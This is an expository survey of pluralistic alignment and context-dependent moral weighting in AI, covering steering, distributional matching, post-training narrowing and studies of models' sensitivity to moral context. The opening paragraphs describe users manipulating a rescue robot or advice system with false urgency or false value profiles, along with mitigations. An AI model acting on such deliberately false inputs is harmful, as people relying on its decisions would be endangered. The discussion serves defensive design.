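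Callers could manipulate Szabo and Modgil's product rule more directly, because FROBO gives utilitarianism less weight when time is short. A caller who wanted the robot to go right could falsely report that the roof would collapse within seconds, without mentioning the insulin, the patient or ethics. If users can declare their own profiles, they could manipulate Dognin and colleagues' system in a similar way. For example, someone who wants approval for exposing a colleague's secret could claim to care little about loyalty.

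The engineer can limit this by taking contextual features from sources that users can't edit, such as the robot's clock and temperature sensors. Some features must still come from language, because no sensor can detect that a situation is morally novel. For those, she could have the system calculate the weights from several differently worded accounts of the same case and refer the decision to a person if the weights differ. This would catch weights that depend on phrasing, but not a lie that appears in every account.

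## Are steerable and distributional pluralism forms of context-weighted aggregation?

Steerable and distributional pluralism can both, in principle, be forms of context-weighted aggregation, because the same formula describes both and its weights can change with context. In most existing systems, however, the weights depend on the user's instructions or on a population the developers chose, and there is no bargaining between moral views.

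The systems in the previous section use several delegates to reach one decision. Research on "pluralistic alignment" tries to make one language model useful to people whose values differ. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined three forms of pluralism that a model might have:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable.
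- A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever perspective someone specifies, such as a culture, a school of thought or a single value.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Suppose Maya asks a chatbot whether to reveal a secret she promised to keep, and 60% of people in her country would reveal it. An Overton-pluralistic chatbot would give her the case for each choice. A chatbot steered towards Kantian ethics would probably tell her to keep her promise. A distributionally pluralistic chatbot would recommend revealing the secret in 60% of its answers to this question and keeping it in the other 40%.

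### Speeches, one delegate and a lottery

An Overton-pluralistic answer is like a transcript of a moral parliament's speeches with no vote at the end. The comparison with a weighted parliament fails because the weights hardly matter. Once a view has enough support to count as reasonable, it gets no more space for having more support, so a view held by 10% of people may get as much space as one held by 80%. In the roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has. An Overton answer also leaves the decision to the reader, which may suit Maya but doesn't help FROBO choose which of the two rooms to enter.

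Steering gives one delegate all the weight. But anyone who steers a model has already chosen a view, whereas a parliament is for people who don't know which view to follow or can't agree on one. If the chosen perspective belongs to a group, such as the citizens of Japan, the group's members may disagree, and the model still has to combine their views without instructions for doing so.

Distributional answering resembles a lottery in which each view's chance of being chosen equals its share of the population. Newberry and Ord's delegates negotiate before their lottery, but distributional answering involves no negotiation. The model also draws again for every user, so no single decision applies to everyone.

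People with different moral views can also give the same answer. One person may tell Maya to keep the secret because promises are binding, and another because revealing it would do harm. A survey of answers counts these two responses together, so a model could match the survey perfectly without representing either view.

### One formula, two contexts

To bring moral views into the distributional case, let *c*ₖ(*t*) be the weight of view *t* in context *k*. The chance that the model gives answer *y* is then

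P(*y*, in context *k*) = Σ *c*ₖ(*t*) × P(*y*, according to *t*), summed over all views *t*.

Steering sets the weight of the requested view to 1 and all the others to 0. Matching a fixed population sets each view's weight to its share of that population.

Suppose Maya could also ask her friend to release her from the promise. In the first context, the consequences of each choice are clear, and the weights are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. In the second, the consequences are hard to predict, and the weights are 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for deontology. Szabo and Modgil's product rule gave FROBO the same figures for the left-hand room.

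| Answer | Utilitarian's chance of giving it | Deontologist's chance of giving it | Model, first context | Model, second context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the secret | 70% | 0% | 42% | 9% |
| Keep the secret | 10% | 80% | 38% | 71% |
| Ask to be released | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Bargaining delegates might settle on asking for release every time if, on each view, it is nearly as good as the best answer. But the mixture recommends it to only a fifth of users in either context, because it is not often the answer on either view alone.

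We can't tell from the answers alone whether the weights have changed. Suppose the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4 in the second context, but the utilitarian's chances change to 15%, 65% and 20%, perhaps because revealing the secret now looks riskier. The model's answers would then have the same distribution as in the last column. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports a similar problem with steering models towards an organisation's policies. In one domain, models that differed greatly in how well their decision process followed the policy were about equally accurate in their outputs.

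### Modular Pluralism

In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) built an early system that uses the mixture formula explicitly. They fine-tuned six small "community" models on news and social media from the left, centre and right. Each community model comments on a question. A larger model reads each comment separately and gives each possible answer a probability. The system then takes a weighted average of the six sets of probabilities. The weights are population shares, such as the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States. They don't vary with context, so a question about euthanasia gets the same weights as one about taxes.

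The same models can also support the other two forms of pluralism. For steering, the larger model picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its answer on it. For an Overton answer, it summarises all the comments, but the summaries are unreliable. They reflected a given community's comment only about half the time, and about a third of their sentences contained material that no community model had supplied. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the separate summary by training a single small model to present several perspectives.

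*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that the mixture is accurate only if each community model represents its community well, a strong assumption that is hard to test. Even perfect population shares would not correct a model of Republican opinion trained only on a few news sites.

### Measuring the match

To test distributional pluralism, researchers usually put survey questions to a model and compare the probability it gives each option with the share of people who chose it. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* is the population's distribution, *Q* is the model's and *M* is the average of the two, then

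JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*(*y*) log(*P*(*y*)/*M*(*y*)) + ½ Σ *Q*(*y*) log(*Q*(*y*)/*M*(*y*)), summed over all answers *y*.

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is larger whenever the divergence is between 0 and 1.

| Population's split | Model always gives the majority answer | Model tosses a coin |
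|---|---|---|
| 60:40 | 0.24 | 0.007 |
| 95:5 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

On an evenly divided question, a model with no information about public opinion can get an excellent score by giving each answer equal probability. A good test therefore also needs questions on which most people agree.

Feng and colleagues used both kinds. They set the targets themselves rather than taking them from surveys, choosing certainty for clear moral choices from the MoralChoice dataset and an even split for ambiguous ones. Ordinary post-trained models did well on the clear cases but were overconfident on the ambiguous ones, while base models had the opposite problem. Modular Pluralism fell between them, and its overall distance from the targets was on average 16.1% lower than that of the best alternative.

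On GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of opinion surveys from many countries, the system reduced the distance by 14.9% on average. The reduction was 25.8% for the United States but only 9.3% for Nigeria, probably because most of the community models' training data came from American sources. Adding a model trained on texts about African culture reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7% on average.

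A study may claim to match a distribution without measuring frequencies. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reclassifies one such study as Overton pluralism because it tested whether the model covered the range of human answers, not how often the model gave each one.

### Does post-training narrow the answers?

Language models first learn to predict text. If 60% of the relevant passages favour revealing secrets like Maya's, the best prediction gives that answer a probability of 60%. Developers then post-train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which can raise that probability well above 60%.

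Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) explain in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that, under the standard method, the ideal model's odds in favour of the better-rated answer are the original odds multiplied by *e*^(*β*Δ). Δ is the difference in reward, and *β* is larger when developers let the model move further from its original behaviour. If the original split is 60:40 in favour of the better-rated answer and Δ is 0.1, that answer's share rises to 80% when *β* is 10 and to 99.6% when *β* is 50.

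Most of the evidence supports this. In the roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that nearly all the post-trained ones were further from human answers. For Gemma 7B, the distance from American answers to GlobalOpinionQA rose from 0.36 to 0.52. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared three newer model families on seven datasets. The post-trained version diverged more in 20 of 21 comparisons, and the exception was an artificial task about drawing from an urn.

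The base models may do better partly because they are less certain in general, as the coin-tossing example suggests. Both studies also relied mainly on open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they are limited evidence about today's leading systems.

The narrowing may also depend on the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the Olmo 3 models through successive stages of post-training, testing 13 models on 15 tasks. The same method reduced diversity by different amounts depending on the earlier training data.

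A narrow default would matter less if users could still steer the model away from it. Dierking and colleagues tested this with everyday dilemmas. Each offered two actions, one for each side of a cultural disagreement such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side. With ordinary fine-tuning, the models soon chose that side on nearly every new question. As training continued, they also became worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the other side.

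In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which answer matched the requested perspective. When the researchers retrained Llama only to recognise the matching answers, both recognition and steering rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default mostly stayed the same. The two tasks were worded similarly, so some of the improvement may come from practice with that wording. The experiment also used deliberately one-sided training, whereas commercial developers combine many objectives.

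### Training models to vary their answers

Spectrum Tuning uses more than 90 tasks that have many valid answers, including opinion surveys and individual preferences. The researchers trained base models on some of these tasks and kept the others for testing. Each training example contains a description followed by several answers from the same source in random order. The model learns to predict only the answers. It must predict the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of real answers. It can use the earlier answers to predict the later ones.

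Bayes' rule does justify changing the weights when a model has to predict one person's answers. Suppose the model starts with weights of 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. If the person advises keeping Maya's secret, the weights become 0.16 and 0.84, given the chances in the table above. The answer is evidence about which view this person holds, not about which view is correct.

Spectrum Tuning matched human answers better than the base model in 10 of the 21 comparisons described earlier, equally well in 10 and worse in one. For Gemma 3 on GlobalOpinionQA, the divergence from human answers was 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 0.094 for the base model and 0.270 for the ordinary post-trained version. The gain over base models is small, but Spectrum-tuned models put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, while base models put only about half on them.

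Dierking and colleagues propose letting the developer set a target for how often each perspective should appear. If ordinary post-training would give a perspective a share *p* and its target is *q*, the resulting share is proportional to

*p*^(1 − *a*) × *q*^*a*,

where *a* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strictly the developer enforces the target. Suppose ordinary training would leave a minority perspective with 1% of the answers and the target is 40%. With *a* at 0.5, the perspective gets 7.6%, and even at 0.9 it gets only 30%.

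The target mix of perspectives can differ between prompts, so a developer could enter context-dependent weights directly. In the version that Dierking and colleagues tested, however, the model only had to match the target on average across all prompts about the same disagreement. In two preliminary tests with one small model, this requirement moved the mix closer to the target while training rewarded one side of a different disagreement.

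### Delegates built from values

Modular Pluralism represents communities, whereas a moral parliament needs delegates for moral views. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) come closer to this in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. One language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model uses the description to predict how likely the person is to give each answer to a new question. For a question about refusing a vaccine, the second model gave a 94% chance of "immoral" for a profile that put the collective good first, and a 92% chance of "moral" for one that emphasised individual liberty.

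On four large datasets, the profiles preserved over 70% of the useful information in the original ratings. They predicted answers better than demographic facts did on every dataset with demographic data except a survey of American political opinion.

The researchers also sorted people into a few groups with similar profiles. Two groups captured 51% of the useful information for the political survey, but grouping worked much less well for a dataset of moral judgements covering some 4,000 values. This suggests a parliament with two or three delegates may leave out much of what people disagree about.

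Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, came closer to a mixture with context-dependent weights. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, along with 51,776 judgements from commenters. They sorted the commenters' reasons into 60 values and estimated how often each value came up in each topic. For each dilemma, their program repeatedly draws a small set of weighted values from the topic's distribution and prompts a language model to judge the case by them.

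The share of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by 8 percentage points on average, compared with 22 for the best earlier method, a panel of several models. On the most divisive dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. But Russo and colleagues estimated the value frequencies from the same dataset they used for testing, so the method might do worse on other data. The weights also change only with the topic, not with other context such as a shortage of time or a doubtful forecast.

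### A different answer for each user

Matching a population makes sense if the model is simulating a survey, but is harder to defend when someone needs advice. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that sampling hides the plurality it is supposed to represent, because each person sees only one answer. Russo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest combining several perspectives in one reply, as an Overton-pluralistic model would.

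Random advice also treats similar people differently for no reason that either could accept. And a user who dislikes the first answer can ask again. In Maya's second context, the model advises revealing the secret only 9% of the time, but if she asks ten times, she has about a 60% chance of hearing that advice at least once. Instead of drawing an answer at random, a model could convey the distribution by telling her that most people would keep the secret and a minority would reveal it.

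No such summary is available when a machine has to act. In the roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. A robot in a fire is a clear example.

### Which population should a model match?

The weights in the mixture depend on whose views count. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists global users, local communities, experts and historically marginalised groups as candidates. It adds that inequality shapes the opinions surveys record, and that those opinions change over time and between contexts. A model that matched last year's survey would therefore preserve last year's opinions and the inequality that shaped them.

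Developers often choose a population by default because it is the one they have data on. Russo and colleagues use people who comment on a Reddit forum, and they acknowledge that this group may not represent the wider public. For many open-ended questions, there are no data on how often people give each answer. A developer then has to extrapolate from other questions or use a language model to guess, and neither result has the authority of a poll.

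### Stereotyped delegates

A common way to steer a model towards a group is to tell it to answer as, say, a 60-year-old woman. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) questions whether such prompts capture the diversity within a group or only its superficial associations. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) cites evidence that models portray some groups, particularly marginalised ones, as less diverse than they are. According to *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026), Liu and colleagues also found that models sometimes replaced the position they were told to take with an attitude stereotypically associated with the persona's demographic group.

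Russo and colleagues also found that personas didn't bring models closer to human judgements. Models given an age and gender drawn from the forum's users were 29 points away, compared with 25 for GPT-4o-mini without a persona.

*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) tries to keep the variety within each group by obtaining answers from several perspectives and combining them first within groups, then across groups. The method requires data on the population's make-up but not on its opinions. Value profiles avoid demographic labels, but they are still guesses about a person's values. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several sets of values might explain the same ratings, and that people may not want a machine to infer theirs. They suggest letting people edit their own profiles.

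### Minorities in the mixture

Proportional answers make a minority view visible but do little to help the people who hold it. If 3% of a population is vegan, a model that matches the population would give a vegan user a vegan answer only 3% of the time. Steering serves her better because an assistant that knows she is vegan can suggest vegan recipes every time. The loss of steerability that Dierking and colleagues found could therefore harm minorities more than a narrow default would.

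If the target is an average over many prompts, a view can also get its full share and still lose on the questions its holders care about most, as with average weights over many decisions. A model could meet a 60:40 target across ten questions by giving the minority's answer only to the four least important. Setting a target for each prompt would prevent this, but the model would then have to vary its answer when different people asked the same question.

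Steering can't help when one decision binds everyone. If an AI system samples a policy for a whole town, supporters of a view with a tenth of the weight have a 10% chance of getting everything they want and may otherwise get nothing. They can't exchange that chance for a compromise or block the policy they consider worst.

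## Do language models weigh moral views by context as people do?

People become more willing to break a moral rule when a dilemma gives them an extra reason to do so. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, found the same for nearly all of the 22 language models they tested. But people and models seem to respond most strongly to different reasons. It is also unclear whether either gives moral views different weights in different contexts, because the main studies record only verdicts, and a verdict can change while the weights stay the same.

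### Inferring weights from choices

A fair test needs pairs of cases that differ in one contextual fact, human judgements of both cases, and a way to infer from the answers how much weight each moral view has.

One pair of cases is not enough to tell whether a model's weights or its scores have changed. For example, a model might be less willing to break a promise to save two people when it is in a hurry. Either change could explain its answers, as with the chatbot that Maya asked about a secret.

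A researcher can learn more by varying the stakes within each context. For example, she could write versions in which breaking the promise saves one, two or five people, and in which the promise has a seriousness of 1, 2 or 3. She could then fit a formula for the log odds of breaking the promise, which are the logarithm of the chance of breaking it divided by the chance of keeping it:

log odds = *a* × (people saved) − *b* × (seriousness of the promise).

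Here *a* measures how strongly the model responds to consequences and *b* how strongly it responds to the rule. If these numbers reflect the weights of utilitarianism and deontology, utilitarianism's share of the total weight is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The table shows invented results for two models that give the same answers when they have plenty of time.

| Context | *a* | *b* | Utilitarian weight |
|---|---|---|---|
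| Plenty of time, both models | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| In a hurry, model X | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| In a hurry, model Y | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Under time pressure, both models respond half as strongly to the number of people saved. Model X gives utilitarianism less weight. Model Y responds half as strongly to every factor, so its answers become more random but its weights stay the same.

The figure of 0.6 depends on the units, because counting people in pairs would double *a*. However, model X's ratio of *a* to *b* falls from 1.5 to 0.43 between contexts, and it would fall by the same factor of 3.5 in any units.

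Doubts about the facts can still mislead the researcher. If a third model gave a rushed rescue half the chance of working, *a* would fall to 0.3 while *b* stayed at 0.4. The formula would give a utilitarian weight of 0.43, although the weight had not changed. The researcher therefore needs to ask the model for the expected number of people saved and put that number into the formula. Shou and Song similarly asked their participants how likely each outcome was.

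A test of whether models weigh moral views by context also has to rule out reactions to wording. Sauter and Schirmer cite earlier studies in which models changed their answers when researchers reordered the options or paraphrased the question. A good test therefore includes pairs of cases that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the weather. If changing the weather affects the answers as much as a shortage of time does, the model is probably not responding to anything moral.

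Scoring a model only on whether it agrees with the majority can also hide a failure to respond to context. Suppose 55% of people would break a promise in one context and 95% in another. A model that always breaks it agrees with the majority both times but misses the change. Comparing the distribution of the model's answers with that of people's answers, using a measure such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, would reveal the error.

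### Three reasons to break a rule

Sauter and Schirmer come closest to running such a test. They started from 302 dilemmas in the MoralChoice dataset, each with one action that breaks a moral rule and one that doesn't. In one of them, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. GPT-4o then wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, which the researchers checked by hand:

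- A consequentialist variation spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, for instance that it would prevent greater loss of life.
- An emotional variation describes the suffering vividly, with details such as terrified screams.
- A relational variation replaces strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that the hostages become "your family".

Each model answered each version 60 times, in three question formats and with the options in both orders. Averaging these answers prevents a bias toward the first option from looking like a moral judgement. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. Most variations made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it.

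The researchers also put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of each dilemma. The table gives the average increase in rule-breaking, in percentage points. The averages for all models come from the 108 dilemmas that had all three variations, so the people and the models did not answer exactly the same set of dilemmas.

| Variation | People | All 22 models | GPT-5.1 |
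|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Emotional | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Relational | 12 | 5 | 5 |

The models responded most to an explicit benefit, while people responded most to a family tie. The ranking for people is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 4 to 13 points for the benefit and from 5 to 19 for the family tie. The survey also told people to go with their gut feeling, which Sauter and Schirmer point out may have favoured emotional and family considerations over arguments about outcomes.

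Averages can hide large differences in particular cases. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, spelling out the benefits shifted people's answers moderately but completely reversed some models' answers. In another dilemma, a military order to stand down left civilians at risk. All three variations shifted people's answers a lot but hardly changed the models' answers, perhaps because developers train models to follow instructions.

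Sauter and Schirmer calculated how strongly the effects of context on people and on models correlated across all 20 dilemmas. A correlation of 1 would mean that context affected the model most in the same dilemmas where it affected people most. The three correlations were between 0.03 and 0.11 for GPT-5.1, and between 0.28 and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. OpenHermes, a small open model, reached 0.61 on the emotional variations, although it agreed with people on only 35% of the original dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model's agreement with people on the original cases poorly predicts whether it responds to context as they do.

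But low correlations are weak evidence of a real difference. If the survey divided its 132 participants evenly among the four versions, about 33 people judged each one. The measured shift for a single dilemma then has a standard error of more than 10 percentage points, about as large as the average shift. Even a model that responded to context exactly as people do might show a low correlation with such noisy data.

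On average, added context shifted models that strictly followed rules in the original dilemmas about as much as it shifted models that broke rules more readily. A developer who tests a model only on plain cases may therefore be surprised by what it does when a user adds a moving story. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study shifted less than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more. Letting GPT-5.1 reason before answering changed its average shifts by less than two points. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among the newest models tested, date from 2025, and later models may behave differently.

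### Did the weights change?

These shifts don't establish that either people or models change their weights. Sauter and Schirmer give the example of someone who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but might do so for her own child. Suppose she has fixed weights of 0.4 for utilitarianism, 0.5 for a view that forbids breaking the law and 0.1 for a view that puts family first. Utilitarianism favours smuggling by 1 point in both cases, and the law-abiding view opposes it by 1 point in both. The family view is indifferent about the stranger but favours smuggling for the child by 3 points. The weighted totals are then:

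Stranger: 0.4 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = −0.1

Child: 0.4 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.2

She smuggles only for her child, and her weights are the same in both cases. The consequentialist variations raise a similar problem. The researchers tried to keep the outcomes fixed, but a reader told that killing the gang's leader would "prevent greater loss of life" may reasonably conclude that more lives are at stake than they had assumed, which changes the utilitarian score.

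The study also has no control for morally irrelevant changes, as Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge, and all of its variations favour breaking the rule. A model that followed the latest hint in the text would therefore appear sensitive to moral context. Variations that favour keeping the rule, such as a reminder of what the victim would lose, would show whether a model does this.

### A dial for context

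Sauter and Schirmer also changed how strongly context affects one model, Llama 3.1 8B, by altering its activations, the numbers that represent a text inside the model. For each of 106 dilemmas, they subtracted the activations for the original from those for the variation. They averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the variation had made the model more likely to break the rule. The average is a direction that researchers can add to or subtract from the activations while the model is answering.

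On 32 other dilemmas, subtracting five times this direction cancelled or reversed the effect of the variations, and adding five times the direction strengthened it. The model's scores on tests of general ability and ethics fell by 1 to 3 percentage points. Telling the model to disregard the added consideration reduced the effect more than subtracting the direction did, but only for the consequentialist variation.

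An engineer might want such a dial to make a legal assistant strict about rules and a personal assistant more attentive to family ties. But the researchers built the direction from cases in which context increased rule-breaking, so it may partly represent a general readiness to break rules. This would explain why subtracting enough of it made the model stricter in the variations than it had been in the original dilemmas. An engineer who turned the dial down to make a model ignore emotional appeals might instead get one that makes no exceptions. The method also doesn't identify any moral view, so an engineer couldn't use it to set utilitarianism's weight to, say, 0.3.

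### COMETH

Instead of comparing a finished model with people, a program can learn from people how context changes their judgements. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, built such a program, called COMETH. They wrote 300 short scenarios about six acts, such as stealing and euthanasia, with 50 scenarios for each. They then asked 101 people, mostly Spanish or French, to respond to what the person in each scenario had done with blame, support or a neutral answer. COMETH works in four steps:

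1. A language model reduces each scenario to its central act, so that the program can compare different cases of stealing with one another.
2. For each act, the program groups scenarios that received a similar mix of blame, support and neutral answers. It starts a new group when a scenario's mix is too far from that of every existing group.
3. A language model lists features that the scenarios in each group share, such as explicit consent, and marks which features each scenario has.
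4. The program learns how much each feature counts. It uses the features of a new scenario to choose a group and predicts that group's most common judgement.

One scenario reads, "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night." About 59% of those who judged it supported the farmer, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him. COMETH put the scenario in a group with a very similar mix of judgments. But the language model marked "armed attacker" as one of the features present, though the scenario does not say the stranger was armed. If the language model gets the facts wrong, the program will give weight to features that aren't there.

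Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority judgement in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% for the same three language models when asked directly. Part of the gap comes from unusable answers. Llama 8B failed to give one of the three permitted answers about a third of the time, and the 30% figure seems to count these failures as wrong answers. Qwen, the largest of the three models, always gave a usable answer. Its improvement was clear but smaller, from 45% of scenarios on its own to 59% as part of COMETH.

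Qwen's results also varied greatly by act:

| Act | Qwen alone | COMETH with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Killing to protect someone | 54% | 91% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |

Qwen alone did better than COMETH on illegal protest and both kinds of lying, so COMETH's whole advantage comes from the other three acts. COMETH also learned from the participants' judgements, which Qwen was not given. Morlat and colleagues held back two scenarios at a time to test the learned feature weights, but they seem to have used all 50 to form the groups and the lists of features. A fairer comparison would give Qwen the same judgements as examples and include a simple baseline that always predicts the most common judgement for each act.

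The majority judgement may not match the wider population's view, because only about 17 people judged each scenario. Suppose 55% of the population would support an act and 45% would blame the person who did it. In a random sample of 17, most would blame the person about a third of the time. A program could therefore predict the population's view correctly and still be marked wrong.

Designers of context-dependent weights would probably find COMETH most useful for learning which facts matter to people. Szabo and Modgil chose their contextual features by argument, and COMETH could suggest others from data. But it weights features such as consent, not moral views. If people support euthanasia more often when the patient has explicitly consented, a utilitarian might explain this by the suffering it prevents and a deontologist by the patient's right to decide. The weight on consent is the same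 under both explanations, so it doesn't show how much influence either view has.

### The highest sum or the largest product

Even with the right weights, a machine still needs a rule for combining the views. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people in the United States to choose between the outcomes of two such rules, one that adds up the benefits and one that multiplies them, as Nash bargaining does. Participants imagined that a health department was considering three proposals that would affect three equally large groups. In this example, the figures are reductions in the average cost of a medical visit:

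| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the highest sum, but the third has the largest product. When the two rules disagreed in this way and people saw only the numbers, they chose the largest product in 54% of responses and the highest sum in 17%. Charts raised the share choosing the largest product to between 67% and 76%, whether they showed the sum as areas or the product as volumes. People also preferred the proposal with the largest product to the one that did most for the worst-off group.

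The question's wording may have encouraged this result. Moore and colleagues asked which proposal was the "best compromise", and a plan that gives one group almost nothing doesn't sound much like a compromise. Some participants might have chosen differently if asked which proposal the department should adopt. The sample was also selective, because only about 20% of those who took the qualifying test on reading charts passed.

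The findings support Nash bargaining between moral views only indirectly. The parties in the experiment were groups of people, and their benefits had a common unit, which utilitarianism and deontology lack. The groups were also equally large, so the experiment didn't test how people think influence should vary with a party's size, let alone with context. Moore and colleagues suggest using the same method to study conflicts within one person, such as wanting a burger but worrying about animals.

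The choice of rule matters more often in some datasets than in others. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing collections of judgements. The rules disagreed in about 15% of cases in Value Kaleidoscope, which lists values for and against everyday actions, but in only about 1% of cases in the other two, one of which was the Moral Machine data.

The study also tested language models, including a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the proposal with the largest product even more strongly than people did. But it often failed when both rules recommended the same proposal, which should have been easier. When the benefits were only 1, 51 or 101, people chose the recommended proposal in 64% to 76% of responses with charts and in 42% without. GPT-4 did no better than chance unless the researchers described how to calculate the product. Its apparent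 preference for the largest product may therefore have had another cause, such as a tendency to pick proposals that treat the groups alike. Claude 3 performed similarly, and smaller models did worse. The tested models date from 2023 and early 2024, and current models may handle such comparisons differently.

### Facts already picked out

In all these experiments, researchers gave the models short descriptions that contained little besides the morally important facts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveys 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and finds that nearly all of them used such descriptions. It compares this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%.

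Written tests leave a serious gap for context-dependent weights, because a machine has to detect a contextual fact before it can adjust its weights. A test might state that FROBO has ten seconds left and that its forecast about the insulin is unreliable. In a real fire, FROBO would have to work this out from camera images, alarms and radio messages, most of which have nothing to do with the decision. A model that adjusts its weights perfectly in a written test could still fail in the hospital because it didn't detect that its forecast was unreliable.

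Snoswell and colleagues also counted what the papers measured:

| What the paper tested | Share of the 69 papers |
|---|---|
| Match with a reference answer | 75% |
| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 41% |
| Weighing of morally relevant features | 33% |
| Ability to adopt a different moral outlook on request | 19% |
| Recognising when more information is needed | 4% |

Some of the papers in the third row tested weighing only implicitly, by changing a scenario and recording whether the verdict changed.

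Asking a model for its reasons may not reveal its weights. Sauter and Schirmer mention MoReBench, a 2026 benchmark that assesses the quality of models' moral reasoning, but a model can give excellent reasons that had no influence on its answer. About half the papers in the survey asked models to justify their verdicts, and none checked whether the justifications had determined the verdicts. If a model's stated reason for giving promises more weight is that time was short, a researcher should change the time limit and see whether the answer changes.

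The studies by Sauter and Schirmer and by Morlat and colleagues also weren't designed to test the factors on Szabo and Modgil's list, such as time pressure or the novelty of a situation. Kortenkamp and Moore varied uncertainty, but their participants were students. A new study could give current models the same pairs of dilemmas and vary the number of lives at stake within each pair, as in the promise example. It would also need more varied participants, since 86% of those in Sauter and Schirmer's survey had a European cultural background and 71% were under 35. A machine that learned from them how context matters would apply the judgments of young Europeans wherever it was used.

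Even if a model's weights perfectly matched those of a large and varied sample of people, that would not show that people's weights are the right ones to copy. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, so there is usually no correct answer to score a model against. They prefer to test whether the model's verdicts stay within reasonable bounds, whether it can justify them and whether it treats similar cases alike. Some human responses to context are also unsuitable for a machine that serves the public. People are more willing to break a rule for their own family than for a stranger. This may be forgivable in a parent, but a rescue robot that learned the same habit might go to its owner's relatives first.
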